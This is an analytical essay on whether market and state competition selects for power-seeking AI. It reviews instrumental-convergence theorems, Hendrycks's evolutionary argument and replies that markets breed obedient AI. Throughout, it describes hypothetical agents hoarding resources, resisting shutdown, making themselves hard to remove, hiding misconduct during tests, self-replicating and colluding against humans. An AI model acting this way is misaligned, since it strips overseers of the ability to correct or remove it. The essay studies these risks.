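# Does competition select for power-seeking AI? Markets, rivalry and selection pressure

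## Competition, selection and power-seeking: the terms of the question

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems compete for users, contracts and computing time. The companies that build them compete for customers and investment, and governments compete for military and economic advantage. Researchers in AI safety, economics and philosophy disagree about whether this competition makes AI that accumulates power more common, less common, or neither.

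Four answers have serious defenders. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition selects for AI agents that deceive people and gain power. Others expect competition to select against such agents, because customers buy AI that does what they ask. A third group holds that competition can take power from humans even if no AI system seeks it. A fourth sees rivalry as the main check on power and fears monopoly instead. Some of the disagreement is substantive, and some arises because people use "competition", "selection" and "power" to mean different things.

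### Power-seeking and the reasons for it

An AI system seeks power when it acquires resources, influence or freedom from control beyond what its assigned task needs, whatever its final goal. Suppose a university gives an AI agent the job of booking cloud-computing time for its physicists. Spending the budget on bookings is part of the job, but hoarding credits that no experiment needs, or disabling the script that would switch the agent off at midnight, would be power-seeking. This definition concerns conduct and leaves open whether the system has goals in any deep sense. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, describes much the same conduct: acquiring resources, avoiding shutdown and resisting correction. The definition also covers small cases. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile by the careers-advice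 organisation 80,000 Hours, includes the example of an AI system for scientific research that tried to edit the code limiting its own running time. 80,000 Hours rates such incidents so far as relatively minor.

The standard reason to expect such conduct from a system with an ordinary purpose is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) developed this idea. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose goal is to prove theorems. Money would help it by paying for research assistants and for computers to search the space of possible proofs. Staying switched on would also help, since the system can't prove theorems when it is off. The same applies to a system that books computing time or sells shoes. On this view, an observer who knows nothing about a system's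 final goal can still predict that it will have some reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) bases his criticism on the difference between having a reason to do something and doing it. He distinguishes three claims. "Goal Realization" says that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" adds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" adds that they would do so to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad remarks that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

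Researchers have offered several mathematical theorems to close the gap. The one Thorstad examines most closely, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), models an agent that moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state is, roughly, the value an optimal agent could expect to collect from there on, averaged over the reward functions it might have. Turner and colleagues then shuffle the rewards among the states and count how many shuffles favour each action. If one action opens a larger set of futures than another (strictly, if the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller), then at least as many shuffles favour the first action as favour the second. Shutting down leaves only one future, in which the agent stays shut down, so the count tends to favour staying on. For example, an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2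 or less will shut itself down. If a shuffle swaps the 3 with the value of a state in the next room, the agent will enter that room instead.

Thorstad replies that this is a theorem about avoiding shutdown, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture the further step to accumulating resources at the expense of others. He also thinks the counting argument is too easily reversed. If the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. Either designers then have an easy fix for the danger, or counting options is a poor guide to what a capable agent would do. He further objects that an agent acts on its values, not on shuffled versions of them. If a man helps an old lady across the street, the fact that a permutation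 of his preferences would favour robbing her does not show that he nearly did so. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad also objects to "designer neutrality": the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems, although we want to know what those people's choices will produce.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes an intermediate position. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes, and proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. He proves this for several precise definitions of "wider", but many pairs of options can't be ranked by any of them. The result is strongest for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

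For the question of competition, designer neutrality seems to me the objection that matters.

Developers train real AI systems, customers choose among them, and rivals copy the ones that do well, so the systems' goals are not drawn at random. Whether competition favours power-seeking depends on that process, and neither the theorems nor Thorstad's criticism of them settles the question. Both sides can accept the weaker claim that power is useful for many goals.

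### Three routes from competition to power-seeking

Selection is the route by which competition can produce power-seeking AI without anyone intending it. Selection pressure is the degree to which a trait changes how often people keep, copy or fund whatever has it. Suppose ten firms sell AI booking agents, and one of the agents happens to hoard credits. Its users miss fewer deadlines, so more of them renew, and competitors copy its settings. After a few rounds of renewals, more agents hoard credits, although nobody asked for this and perhaps nobody has noticed it.

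An incentive, by contrast, is a reason for an actor to choose a behaviour. A vendor that sees rivals win customers with faster agents may decide to give its own agent more spending authority or skip a month of testing. Bales and colleagues cite competition between AI companies and between governments as one reason people might deploy dangerous systems, since it encourages rapid progress that may leave too little attention for safety. They also mention that people might deliberately give AI systems power-seeking goals, in which case the argument no longer needs instrumental convergence.

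An agent's reasoning about its rivals can also lead it to seek power. The booking agent may calculate that another university's agent will buy up the remaining capacity on Friday, and so buy it on Thursday. Tarsney points out that power need not be rivalrous. If friends ordering a pizza would all go along with any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings and nobody loses any. But when agents want different things and will not defer, one of them can be sure of its outcome only if the others lack the power to prevent it, so seeking power becomes partly a matter of disempowering them. Rivals therefore give an agent a motive to seek power, but they also reduce its opportunity to gain it. Tarsney notes that in a world with many strong actors, even the strongest cannot aspire to anything like absolute power and the attempt typically carries great risks, so instrumental convergence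 may predict relatively little about what agents do.

Each route needs its own evidence. An experiment in which an AI agent grabs resources after learning of a rival is evidence about how the agent reasons, but it doesn't show whether any customer would renew the agent's contract. Similarly, a record of firms cutting safety tests under pressure is evidence that competition gives them an incentive to do so, though the systems they release may still not seek power.

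### Levels and intensity of competition

Competition also occurs at several levels at once. Within a developer, variants of a model compete for a place in the next version. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes systems that automate this, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own programs, test each new version and build on the versions that worked. Outside the developer, agents from different vendors compete for the same customers, firms compete for revenue and investment, and states compete for military and economic power.

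What is true of competition at one level may not be true at another. Strong competition between firms could make each firm's internal selection stricter, if a single scandal would drive away its customers, or laxer, if the first product released captures the market. Anyone who claims that "competition selects for power-seeking" therefore needs to specify which competitors they mean.

"More competition" is ambiguous too. The intensity of competition depends on how many rivals there are, how easily new ones enter, how thin margins are and how fast others replace the losers. These factors can vary independently. Two firms with near-identical products may fight over margins of one per cent, while twenty firms with loyal customers in separate niches barely compete. A lone incumbent may behave as if it had rivals when entry is cheap.

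### When selection can operate

Of the three routes, only selection has strict preconditions. The biologist Richard Lewontin set them out in 1970, and *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) restates them: individuals vary in their traits, different traits lead to different rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. Together, these conditions are enough for evolution by natural selection, even among things that have no genes or are not alive.

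Each condition has a plausible counterpart in AI. For variation, Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents different side-constraints, such as "don't break the law" and "don't get caught breaking the law". Traits are inherited when a model is duplicated exactly, when a developer builds the next version from the last, and when firms with weaker designs imitate stronger ones. Designs reproduce at different rates because customers renew some agents and drop others, until one design runs in a million copies and another in none.

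*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) disputes the first two, arguing that many AI models are monolithic entities that cannot generate variation by themselves and typically have no offspring. This fairly describes one trained model, but it is less convincing for the surrounding population of models, instructions and agent set-ups, which people vary and copy. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes development methods that already vary and select system prompts (a model's standing instructions) and full models in repeated cycles.

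Selection processes also differ in how much humans control them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find it useful to distinguish "breeder" settings, where humans control the selection, from open "ecosystem" settings, where they do not, but they also want measurable thresholds for telling when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need special controls. Humans may also control only part of the process. In Harris's model (*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, 2026), humans decide which programs receive computing resources, while the AI systems choose which successors to propose.

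### The spread condition

Lewontin's conditions determine whether selection can act, but not its direction or speed. A little arithmetic helps to compare the positions on both. This way of organising the dispute is not a finding from the literature, but it uses the textbook rule, which Harris sets out, that a type's share after selection is its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness.

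Let *s* be the advantage of a power-seeking variant per round: with *s* at 5%, it gains 5% on the rest of the population each time customers renew or developers choose what to copy. Let *d* be the probability per round that somebody removes a bearer of the trait, by withdrawing the system or by training the trait out of it. Each round then multiplies the ratio of the variant to everything else by (1 + *s*)(1 − *d*), and the variant spreads when

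(1 + *s*)(1 − *d*) > 1.

A variant that starts at 1% of the population is outnumbered 99 to 1, so its ratio to the rest must grow 99-fold for it to reach half. With no removal and an advantage of 5% per round, that takes about 94 rounds, because 1.05^94 is roughly 99. With an advantage of 20%, it takes about 25 rounds.

| Advantage *s* | Removal *d* | Ratio multiplied each round by | Rounds from 1% to half |
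|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 1.05 | about 94 |
| 5% | 3% | 1.019 | about 251 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.945 | never (it shrinks) |
| 20% | 0 | 1.20 | about 25 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.08 | about 60 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.96 | never (it shrinks) |

Removal stops the spread when *d* exceeds *s*/(1 + *s*). The threshold is 4.8% for an advantage of 5%, and 16.7% for an advantage of 20%. Overseers can therefore stop the spread without catching every offender, as long as they remove slightly more than this share each round. Replacing losers more often speeds up the spread even when *s* and *d* stay the same. Ninety-four rounds last almost eight years if customers reconsider monthly, but about three months if an automated process reselects daily.

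A variant with a 5% advantage that begins as one in 10,000 needs about 189 rounds to reach half, and a rarer one needs longer. Lo and Zhao prove, in a related model, that adaptation by selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted type is rare enough at the outset, but that the time no longer depends on initial rarity once individuals can learn and pass on what they learned. AI development also allows learned habits to be passed on. A developer that trains a habit into its main model, knowingly or not, and moves all its users to the new version can take the habit from absent to universal among them in a single round.

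The arithmetic holds *s* constant, although hoarding credits may give less of an advantage once every agent hoards. It also counts the agents that have a trait, not the resources each one controls. Concentration of power has to be measured separately, because a variant stuck at 1% of the population could still control most of the computing capacity.

Competition can plausibly raise *s*, because when margins are thin, a small gain from overstepping may decide who gets the contract. It could raise or lower *d*. Customers with alternatives can drop an agent that oversteps, and rivals have a motive to expose it, which raises *d*. But vendors in a hurry may test less and withdraw fewer agents, which lowers it. Suppose greater rivalry lifts *s* from 5% to 20%. If *d* stays at 3%, a variant that was spreading slowly now spreads much faster; if *d* also rises to 20%, the variant dies out. People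 who expect competition to produce power-seeking AI assume that removal is weak or falling, while those who trust the market expect buyers to keep removal high, or doubt that overstepping gives an agent any advantage with buyers.

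## The case that competition selects for power-seeking AI

Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to reward AI systems that overstep and to make them less likely to be removed. He argued in 2023 that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because firms and states under pressure let their safety measures slip, and the designs that spread best then survive. He also argued that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If he is right about both, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish even though nobody set out to build them that way. A few careful developers would not change this, since others would build less scrupulous agents and outcompete them.

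"Selfish" here describes an agent that increases the spread of its own information, often at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, bears no malice towards the ant it infects, but it makes the ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's new host. For an AI agent, the information is whatever developers and rivals copy, such as its code, trained parameters or general design.

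### Selection among AI designs

Hendrycks calls Lewontin's condition of inheritance "retention" and thinks AI development plainly meets it. Even a developer that trains a new model from scratch reuses the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked last time. Traits can also spread to a rival's product without offspring in any ordinary sense. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to Edge, which shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome.

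He bases the general claim on the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 and which contains no reference to genes. In its usual form it is

change in the average trait = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)] / average *w*,

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies that a system leaves, and Δ*z* is the difference between a system and its successors. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures what happens to the trait in transmission. Suppose half of all booking agents hoard credits, and that each hoarder leaves 1.1 copies per round while each of the rest leaves 0.9. Selection alone lifts the hoarders' share from 50% to 55%. But if developers retrain their models between rounds, and one in ten of the hoarders' successors loses the habit, the share ends the round at 49.5%.

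The transmission term weakens the argument more than Hendrycks acknowledges. In his technical appendix, he states Lewontin's conditions with the proviso that systems must retain the variation "without developmental bias", meaning that nothing in how the next generation is made may push the trait one way. Safety training is such a push, even if developers do it badly or push the wrong way. While they do it, Lewontin's conditions don't guarantee which way the trait will move.

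The paper contains no model in which the two forces could be compared. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on an economics blog, objected to drawing extreme conclusions without one, since evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models. Harris has since built a model of this kind for AI systems that design their successors. He replaces mutation with directed design, because mutations are random and roughly reversible and the design of a successor is neither.

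### How a firm hands over its decisions

Hendrycks illustrates the transfer of control with a company that uses AI for advertising. At first, employees write a detailed description of each campaign, the AI system turns it into targeted ads, and people check the results carefully. When months pass without a correction, the checks begin to look like a waste of salaries, so the company drops them. After a year of good results, a manager realises it would be quicker to ask the system for a new campaign based on past successes. The system can do more with an open-ended request if it has money and staff, so the company may give it access to a bank account, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire.

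This story doesn't require the AI system to want anything. Managers take each step for an ordinary reason, and even a monopolist has reason to take the first few, because dropping checks saves money. Competition adds a penalty for keeping the checks. Suppose human review costs 3% of revenue. A company whose profit margin before that cost is 30% can choose to keep its reviewers. If rivals without reviewers have pushed that margin down to 2%, the company will make a loss unless it drops its reviewers too. Companies may therefore hand over some decisions without any competition, but whether they can stop depends on how intense the competition is.

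His military example requires only one determined rival. In a hypothetical war, leaders estimate a 10% chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons if they give the weapons more freedom, and a 100% chance of losing the war if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. If they see defeat as the end of their country, they may accept the 10% risk. The enemy's leaders face the same choice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a broad survey by Hendrycks and co-authors, includes a brief version of the evolutionary argument, in which the AI systems themselves would win the AI race, rather than any state or corporation.

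Hendrycks uses a short history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and became far stronger and more versatile but much harder to understand. Large language models then acquired abilities that their makers neither planned nor predicted, and within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to give bomb-making instructions. This history shows that developers will trade transparency for performance. But opacity only makes misconduct harder to detect, so the history is relevant to the removal rate *d* and gives little evidence that the systems that won were also the ones that sought power.

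### Which agents would spread

Once firms delegate widely and check little, differences between agents start to matter. In Hendrycks's example, an agent told only not to get caught can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. Suppose an illegal shortcut would earn $100,000 and the fine is $1 million. With a one-in-twenty chance of detection, the shortcut gains $50,000 on average, and with a one-in-five chance it loses $100,000. An agent that can tell these cases apart will take the first and decline the second, and its owner will report better results. This gives the agent an advantage in any competition where owners compare results, unless it judges the odds badly or customers can see which rule it follows and object to it.

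Selection for self-preservation requires even less, because the agent doesn't have to be better at its work. Suppose two agents do the same job equally well, but one is easy to switch off and the other is so entangled in daily operations that nobody wants to try. Suppose also that customers drop 10% of ordinary agents each quarter, for various reasons, but only 4% of entangled ones. The ratio of entangled to ordinary agents then grows by a factor of 0.96/0.90, or about 1.067, per quarter, which is an advantage *s* of 6.7%. At that rate, entangled agents would go from 1% of the population to half in about 71 quarters. Hendrycks adds that an agent could speed this up by persuading its operators that an easy off-switch makes it less reliable.

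An agent can avoid removal by hiding the behaviour that would prompt it. Volkswagen installed software that cut its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise again on the road, and Hendrycks expects that AI agents could likewise learn to recognise a test. He also draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's point that human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either, because many people who are capable of both escape punishment by restraining themselves when they might get caught. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models a similar effect, in which repeated alignment testing can make deceptive beliefs universal in a population of models.

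As for power-seeking itself, Hendrycks reasons that an agent with more influence and resources will be better at achieving its creator's goals, so more people will adopt it. It could also use its influence to keep its users from leaving. *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024), a set of lecture slides, lists self-preservation, deception and power-seeking as instrumentally useful for spreading information. This is instrumental convergence again, with propagation in place of the agent's final goal. The agent doesn't have to pursue propagation, or have any goal at all, because only agents that propagate remain to be observed.

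The step from selfishness to power-seeking is weaker than the slides suggest. Ramsey and Tao titled their 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science* *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, and Hendrycks's own appendix gives grounds for distinguishing selfishness from power-seeking. An agent that hoards everything may lose to one that uses its resources to create helpers. Large size can also be a burden, and elephants evolve to be smaller and less powerful where they have no predators. Hendrycks criticises older accounts of AI risk for imagining a machine that takes over the world to make paperclips, since such an agent would do badly against rivals without that obsession. His category of selfish behaviour is also much wider than power-seeking, and includes software that addicts its users and systems that put people out of work by doing what their owners asked.

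So the argument supports the claim that selection will favour agents that gather influence if extra influence helps a design get copied and has few disadvantages for it. Whether AI markets meet these conditions is an empirical question.

### Why cooperation would leave humans out

Evolution has also produced vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours and worker bees that die for the hive. Hendrycks therefore asks whether each of the mechanisms behind such behaviour would extend to humans.

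Kinship can explain the bees' behavior. Under W. D. Hamilton's 1964 rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the relative and *r* their degree of relatedness. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so a gene for helping siblings spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Two copies of one AI model would have an *r* of 1, while a model and a human would have an *r* close to zero. Kin selection would thus make AI systems generous to their own copies at the expense of humans. Hendrycks expects competition between groups to have much the same effect, because a group of only AI systems would outperform a mixed group once the humans in it stopped contributing.

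Reciprocity, the exchange of favours, requires each side to have something to offer. People cooperate with other people but rarely with ravens, and he thinks highly capable AI systems would have as little to gain from us. He accepts that reciprocity might make sense for AI about as capable as a human. This exception is large, because an agent gains a great deal by serving people as long as they pay for computing time and decide which agents to renew. Whether reciprocity fails depends on how far AI has surpassed human abilities, and stronger competition between firms affects this only by making it happen sooner.

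He also doubts that systems will become more moral just by becoming more intelligent. That would protect us only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and the systems acted on them.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Most of Hendrycks's proposals would remove selfish variants faster or stop them from arising. He would train agents to weigh several moral views using a simulated "moral parliament". A theory that people think is 40% likely to be true gets 40% of the delegates, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Because training cannot remove misconduct that an agent conceals, he also proposes an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks unacceptable actions, and automated inspection of a model's internal workings.

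He suggests a "Leviathan" for whole populations of agents, a coalition of AI systems that combines against any member trying to dominate. It works only while no single agent is stronger than all the rest together, and it would be a catastrophe if the members colluded against humans. He also wants regulation like American aviation's, where fatalities fell by 95% in twenty years. He would withhold legal rights from AI for several decades because rights would limit people's ability to remove dangerous systems. He presents these measures as overlapping layers, each with gaps, and warns that evolution will keep producing systems that get through them.

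His most ambitious proposal is that corporations and nations cooperate closely enough to "extinguish competitive pressures". In the paper's optimistic story, which he considers highly improbable, a single trustworthy laboratory sells its AI on such reasonable terms that nobody bothers to build another. People who regard rivalry as the main check on power would see a laboratory without rivals as the danger.

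### Evolvable AI: breeders and ecosystems

Three years later, *Evolvable AI* (2026) made the argument again, with more biology and less economics. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels, an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry, who introduced the idea of "major transitions" in evolution, published it as a Perspective in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They ask when AI systems become able to evolve. By evolvable AI they mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They consider the ability to evolve a better warning sign than human-level intelligence. In a passage quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), they argue that evolvable AI "might pose risks long before it would evolve to that point".

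The danger depends on who controls the reproduction of AI systems. Müller and colleagues distinguish breeder settings from ecosystem settings. Breeders set the criteria of fitness and decide which systems get copied, as farmers do with cattle, whereas in an ecosystem the systems that persist are those that manage to get copied. Müller and colleagues draw partly on decades of experiments in digital evolution, in which pieces of code compete for a resource or at a task, mutate at random and reproduce (NeuroLogica Blog, 2026). According to Boudry, a critic of their article, they think that some current development methods are "edging closer" to the ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests its self-rewriting agents on benchmarks. People still choose the benchmarks, though, so by the article's definitions this remains breeding.

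Breeding can go wrong as well. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that as AI systems grow more complex, people will inevitably judge them by their outward behaviour, and that behavioural tests are poor at finding rare catastrophic failures. For example, an agent that fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 10,000 tasks without a fault, but it will fail about ten times over a million tasks in use. Müller and colleagues also argue that usefulness and controllability conflict, so a breeder who selects for one may lose some of the other.

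They also describe how one scenario could turn into the other. An agent that can deceive people and act independently gains leverage over them. It may use that leverage to acquire further abilities, including copying itself with variations that its copies inherit. It can then evolve without a breeder. Müller and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, and Boudry disputes how close the danger is.

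Software would also evolve faster than organisms do. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes in its account of the article, an AI system can improve by design instead of waiting for a lucky mutation, and it can pass on what it has learned, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built at the forge. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with antibiotic resistance, which bacteria can acquire by taking up genes that quite different lineages have already evolved. It suggests that a language model might similarly work out which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find and incorporate code that provides them. This bears on the spread condition because a useful trait would no longer have to start from one rare bearer and wait for its descendants to multiply.

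Their main recommendation is that humans keep central control over the reproduction of AI systems. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that this control must be "absolute and complete". That requirement seems to conflict with the spread condition, under which removing 10% of offenders per round is enough to stop a trait with a 5% advantage.

But that calculation assumes that all offenders are equally easy to catch. Suppose one in a thousand has a heritable trait that lowers its chance of removal to 2%. The ratio of these offenders to law-abiding agents is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.98, or about 1.03, each round, while the other offenders dwindle. After enough rounds, nearly all the remaining offenders have the trait, and overseers who were removing 10% of offenders each round now remove about 2%. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. Imperfect control can therefore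 select for systems that escape it. Complete control is the safest answer, but not the only conceivable one, because overseers might improve their methods faster than such traits arise.

### What depends on the intensity of competition

Hendrycks regards natural selection as certain once Lewontin's conditions hold, with only its intensity in question. He expects high pressure if AI systems adapt rapidly, if there are many varied systems, or if economic or international competition is intense. These conditions don't always occur together. A monopolist that runs a million varied agents and reselects them every night produces a lot of selection despite having no rivals. Two firms in a price war that both sell the same unmodified model produce almost no selection among AI systems, however thin their margins get.

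| Step in the argument | What it needs at minimum | What more intense competition adds |
|---|---|---|
| Some designs spread faster than others | Variation and copying, even within one firm | Faster replacement of losing designs |
| Firms delegate and check less | A cost saving, even without a rival | A penalty for firms that decline |
| Agents with weaker constraints do better | Owners who compare results, and a low risk of detection | Small gains begin to decide contracts |
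| Agents that are hard to remove accumulate | Differences in how easily users can drop them | Possibly less of it, if rivals make switching easy |
| Cooperation excludes humans | AI that no longer gains from dealing with people | Perhaps an earlier arrival at that point |
| Systems evolve outside human control | One system that copies itself with heritable variation | Hastier testing, and so more chances of escape |

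The ecosystem scenario depends least on markets, because once systems reproduce by themselves, they compete for computing power and energy regardless of what the firms that made them do. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports that these experts expect an efficient self-replicator to eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

Hendrycks's version depends much more on how intense competition is, because of his answer to the objection that humans choose which AI systems to keep. He argues that a firm picking the most competitive model acts on behalf of competition, so he would count nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. His answer is persuasive for a firm that will go under unless it picks the most profitable agent. But a firm with money to spare can turn down a profitable agent it distrusts, and even a firm close to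 failing will turn the agent down if its customers distrust it too.

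## The case that markets select for obedient AI

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make customers' distrust central to *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), a detailed reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions and that AI companies compete hard, but they deny that selfish AI follows. The outcome of selection depends on who selects and for what, and the people who now decide which AI systems to build, approve and buy mostly want systems that follow instructions. In the spread condition, an agent that hoards credits or resists shutdown would have a low or negative *s*, because it serves its buyer worse, and a high *d*, because developers and customers would get rid of it.

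### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and very different processes satisfy them. To sort these processes, Boudry and Friederich borrow from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who proposed in 2009 that evolving populations occupy a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. These include the accuracy of copying and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning whether a small change in design usually makes only a small difference to success. A population with plentiful small variations, accurate but imperfect copying and a smooth landscape is a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves without mutating. Empires are also marginal, since they grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce.

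Boudry and Friederich place AI development towards the margin of Darwinian evolution. Mutations in DNA are undirected and very rare, with at most about one per ten billion base pairs copied after the cell's repairs. But engineers choose most of the changes they make to an AI system and have some idea of the likely effects, much as aircraft designers combine trial and error with aerodynamics. Hendrycks doesn't make clear whether mutation in AI would correspond to copying errors or deliberate changes. Developers also borrow from rivals, especially when companies publish their models, so the lineages of AI systems are tangled. And developers sometimes replace a whole design, whereas evolution would mostly have to modify it in small steps.

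These differences weaken the inference from animals to AI, but they don't all make power-seeking less likely. If a hoarding agent sells well, borrowing spreads the habit to rival products faster than inheritance would. A wholesale redesign can remove or introduce a bad trait in one step. But Boudry and Friederich give most weight to whether an intelligent agent directs the selection. They argue that even if variation were random, selectors with foresight would determine which traits survive.

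### Control over reproduction

Boudry and Friederich use a common test from biology, which counts a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. The test allows for degrees. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates, and animals that escape human control altogether have "gone feral".

Using this test, Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI systems undergo selection, then predicts selfishness, which is a typical result of blind selection. An appendix to his paper explains that biologists attach little theoretical importance to the difference between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference doesn't matter for whether selection occurs, but is crucial for predicting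 what it produces. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and when a dog attacks people, its owner often kills it or stops it from breeding. This process meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it produces dogs that are the opposite of selfish.

AI systems still count as domesticated by this test. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI's staff decided what to build and release, not because GPT-4 made varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos predicted in 2015 that learned systems failing to do what people want would soon die out, while those even slightly better at serving people would multiply.

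Biologists disagree about what counts as domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. This only slightly weakens the argument about AI, which needs only the claim that whoever controls copying can favour the traits they like. But it does mean that calling an AI system "domesticated" doesn't establish how much control people have over its copying, or what they use that control for.

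Boudry and Friederich insist that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and these dogs can injure strangers and sometimes their owners. An army that keeps copying whichever AI system is best at hitting targets fully controls which systems are reproduced, and it gets a more lethal weapon. Similarly, a freight company might favor an agent that could be perfectly obedient while booking every warehouse near a port so that competitors have nowhere to unload. So even if markets do select for AI that obeys its buyer, this gives other people little protection.

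### What machine learning selects

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, independently reached similar conclusions. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) starts from what selection acts on. Every animal descends from ancestors that stayed alive long enough to breed, so self-preservation underlies all its other abilities. Machine learning selects parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), architectures, training procedures and data. It selects them for performance on tasks and does not reward a system for lasting.

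Training also differs in how it uses failures. In gradient descent, the standard method, a program measures the model's error and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it, so even a useless intermediate version helps determine the next one. Suppose a developer trains a booking agent this way, scoring it on whether physicists get their computing time. Tuesday's version replaces Monday's, which gains nothing by having resisted. Many products also consist of several models that start up for a brief task and then stop, so there may be no lasting entity to preserve.

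Drexler compares AI development to animal breeding, but he does not conclude that AI is safe. He worries about systems selected to please people. Social media algorithms selected to maximise engagement have done so, and have caused addiction and polarisation as a result. Language models also learn from text written by people who value survival and pursue power, and they can reproduce these patterns when the context prompts them to. He thinks these patterns are easier to change than drives that a whole organism depends on.

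Drexler's argument is strongest for training and weaker for the market, because customers keep or drop whole products, whatever objective the developers used in training. The entangled agents in Hendrycks's argument would persist even if no training run ever rewarded persistence. Drexler allows for this in a note, which lists economic pressures on AI and corporate entities among the ways self-preserving behaviour could arise, and adds "beware!" In the revised version of January 2026, *The Resource Frame*, the note refers to profit maximisation instead. He regards these as risks that arise under particular conditions and that training, system design and governance can address. But AI companies constantly compete for profit, so his exception applies to much of what is in dispute.

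### When competition has made technology safer

An AI company could lose its market to a less scrupulous rival, whereas a dog breeder rarely goes bankrupt for choosing a gentle puppy. Boudry and Friederich therefore look at industries where firms competed over dangerous machines.

Aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Airlines investigate accidents thoroughly and publish their safety records because passengers care about safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear safety standards also rose over the decades, although early critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors quickly would lower them. Indicators such as the calculated frequency of reactor core damage improved too. Nuclear energy now has one of the lowest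 expected death rates per unit of energy of any source, even counting accidents and waste.

Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition need not erode safety, provided that consumers' preference for safety, strict regulation and liability law shape the selection pressures. Aviation and nuclear power refute the claim that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but they are weaker evidence that competition itself improved safety. Airline passengers bear the risk themselves and hear about crashes, but households can't tell which reactor produced their electricity. The pressure for safe reactors must therefore have come mainly from regulators and from the companies' own fear of accidents.

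Many harms from power-seeking AI would resemble the nuclear case more than the aviation one. If a university's booking agent hoards computing time, the university may benefit while other universities wait. Its purchasing decisions then won't discourage the hoarding, so someone else has to penalize it.

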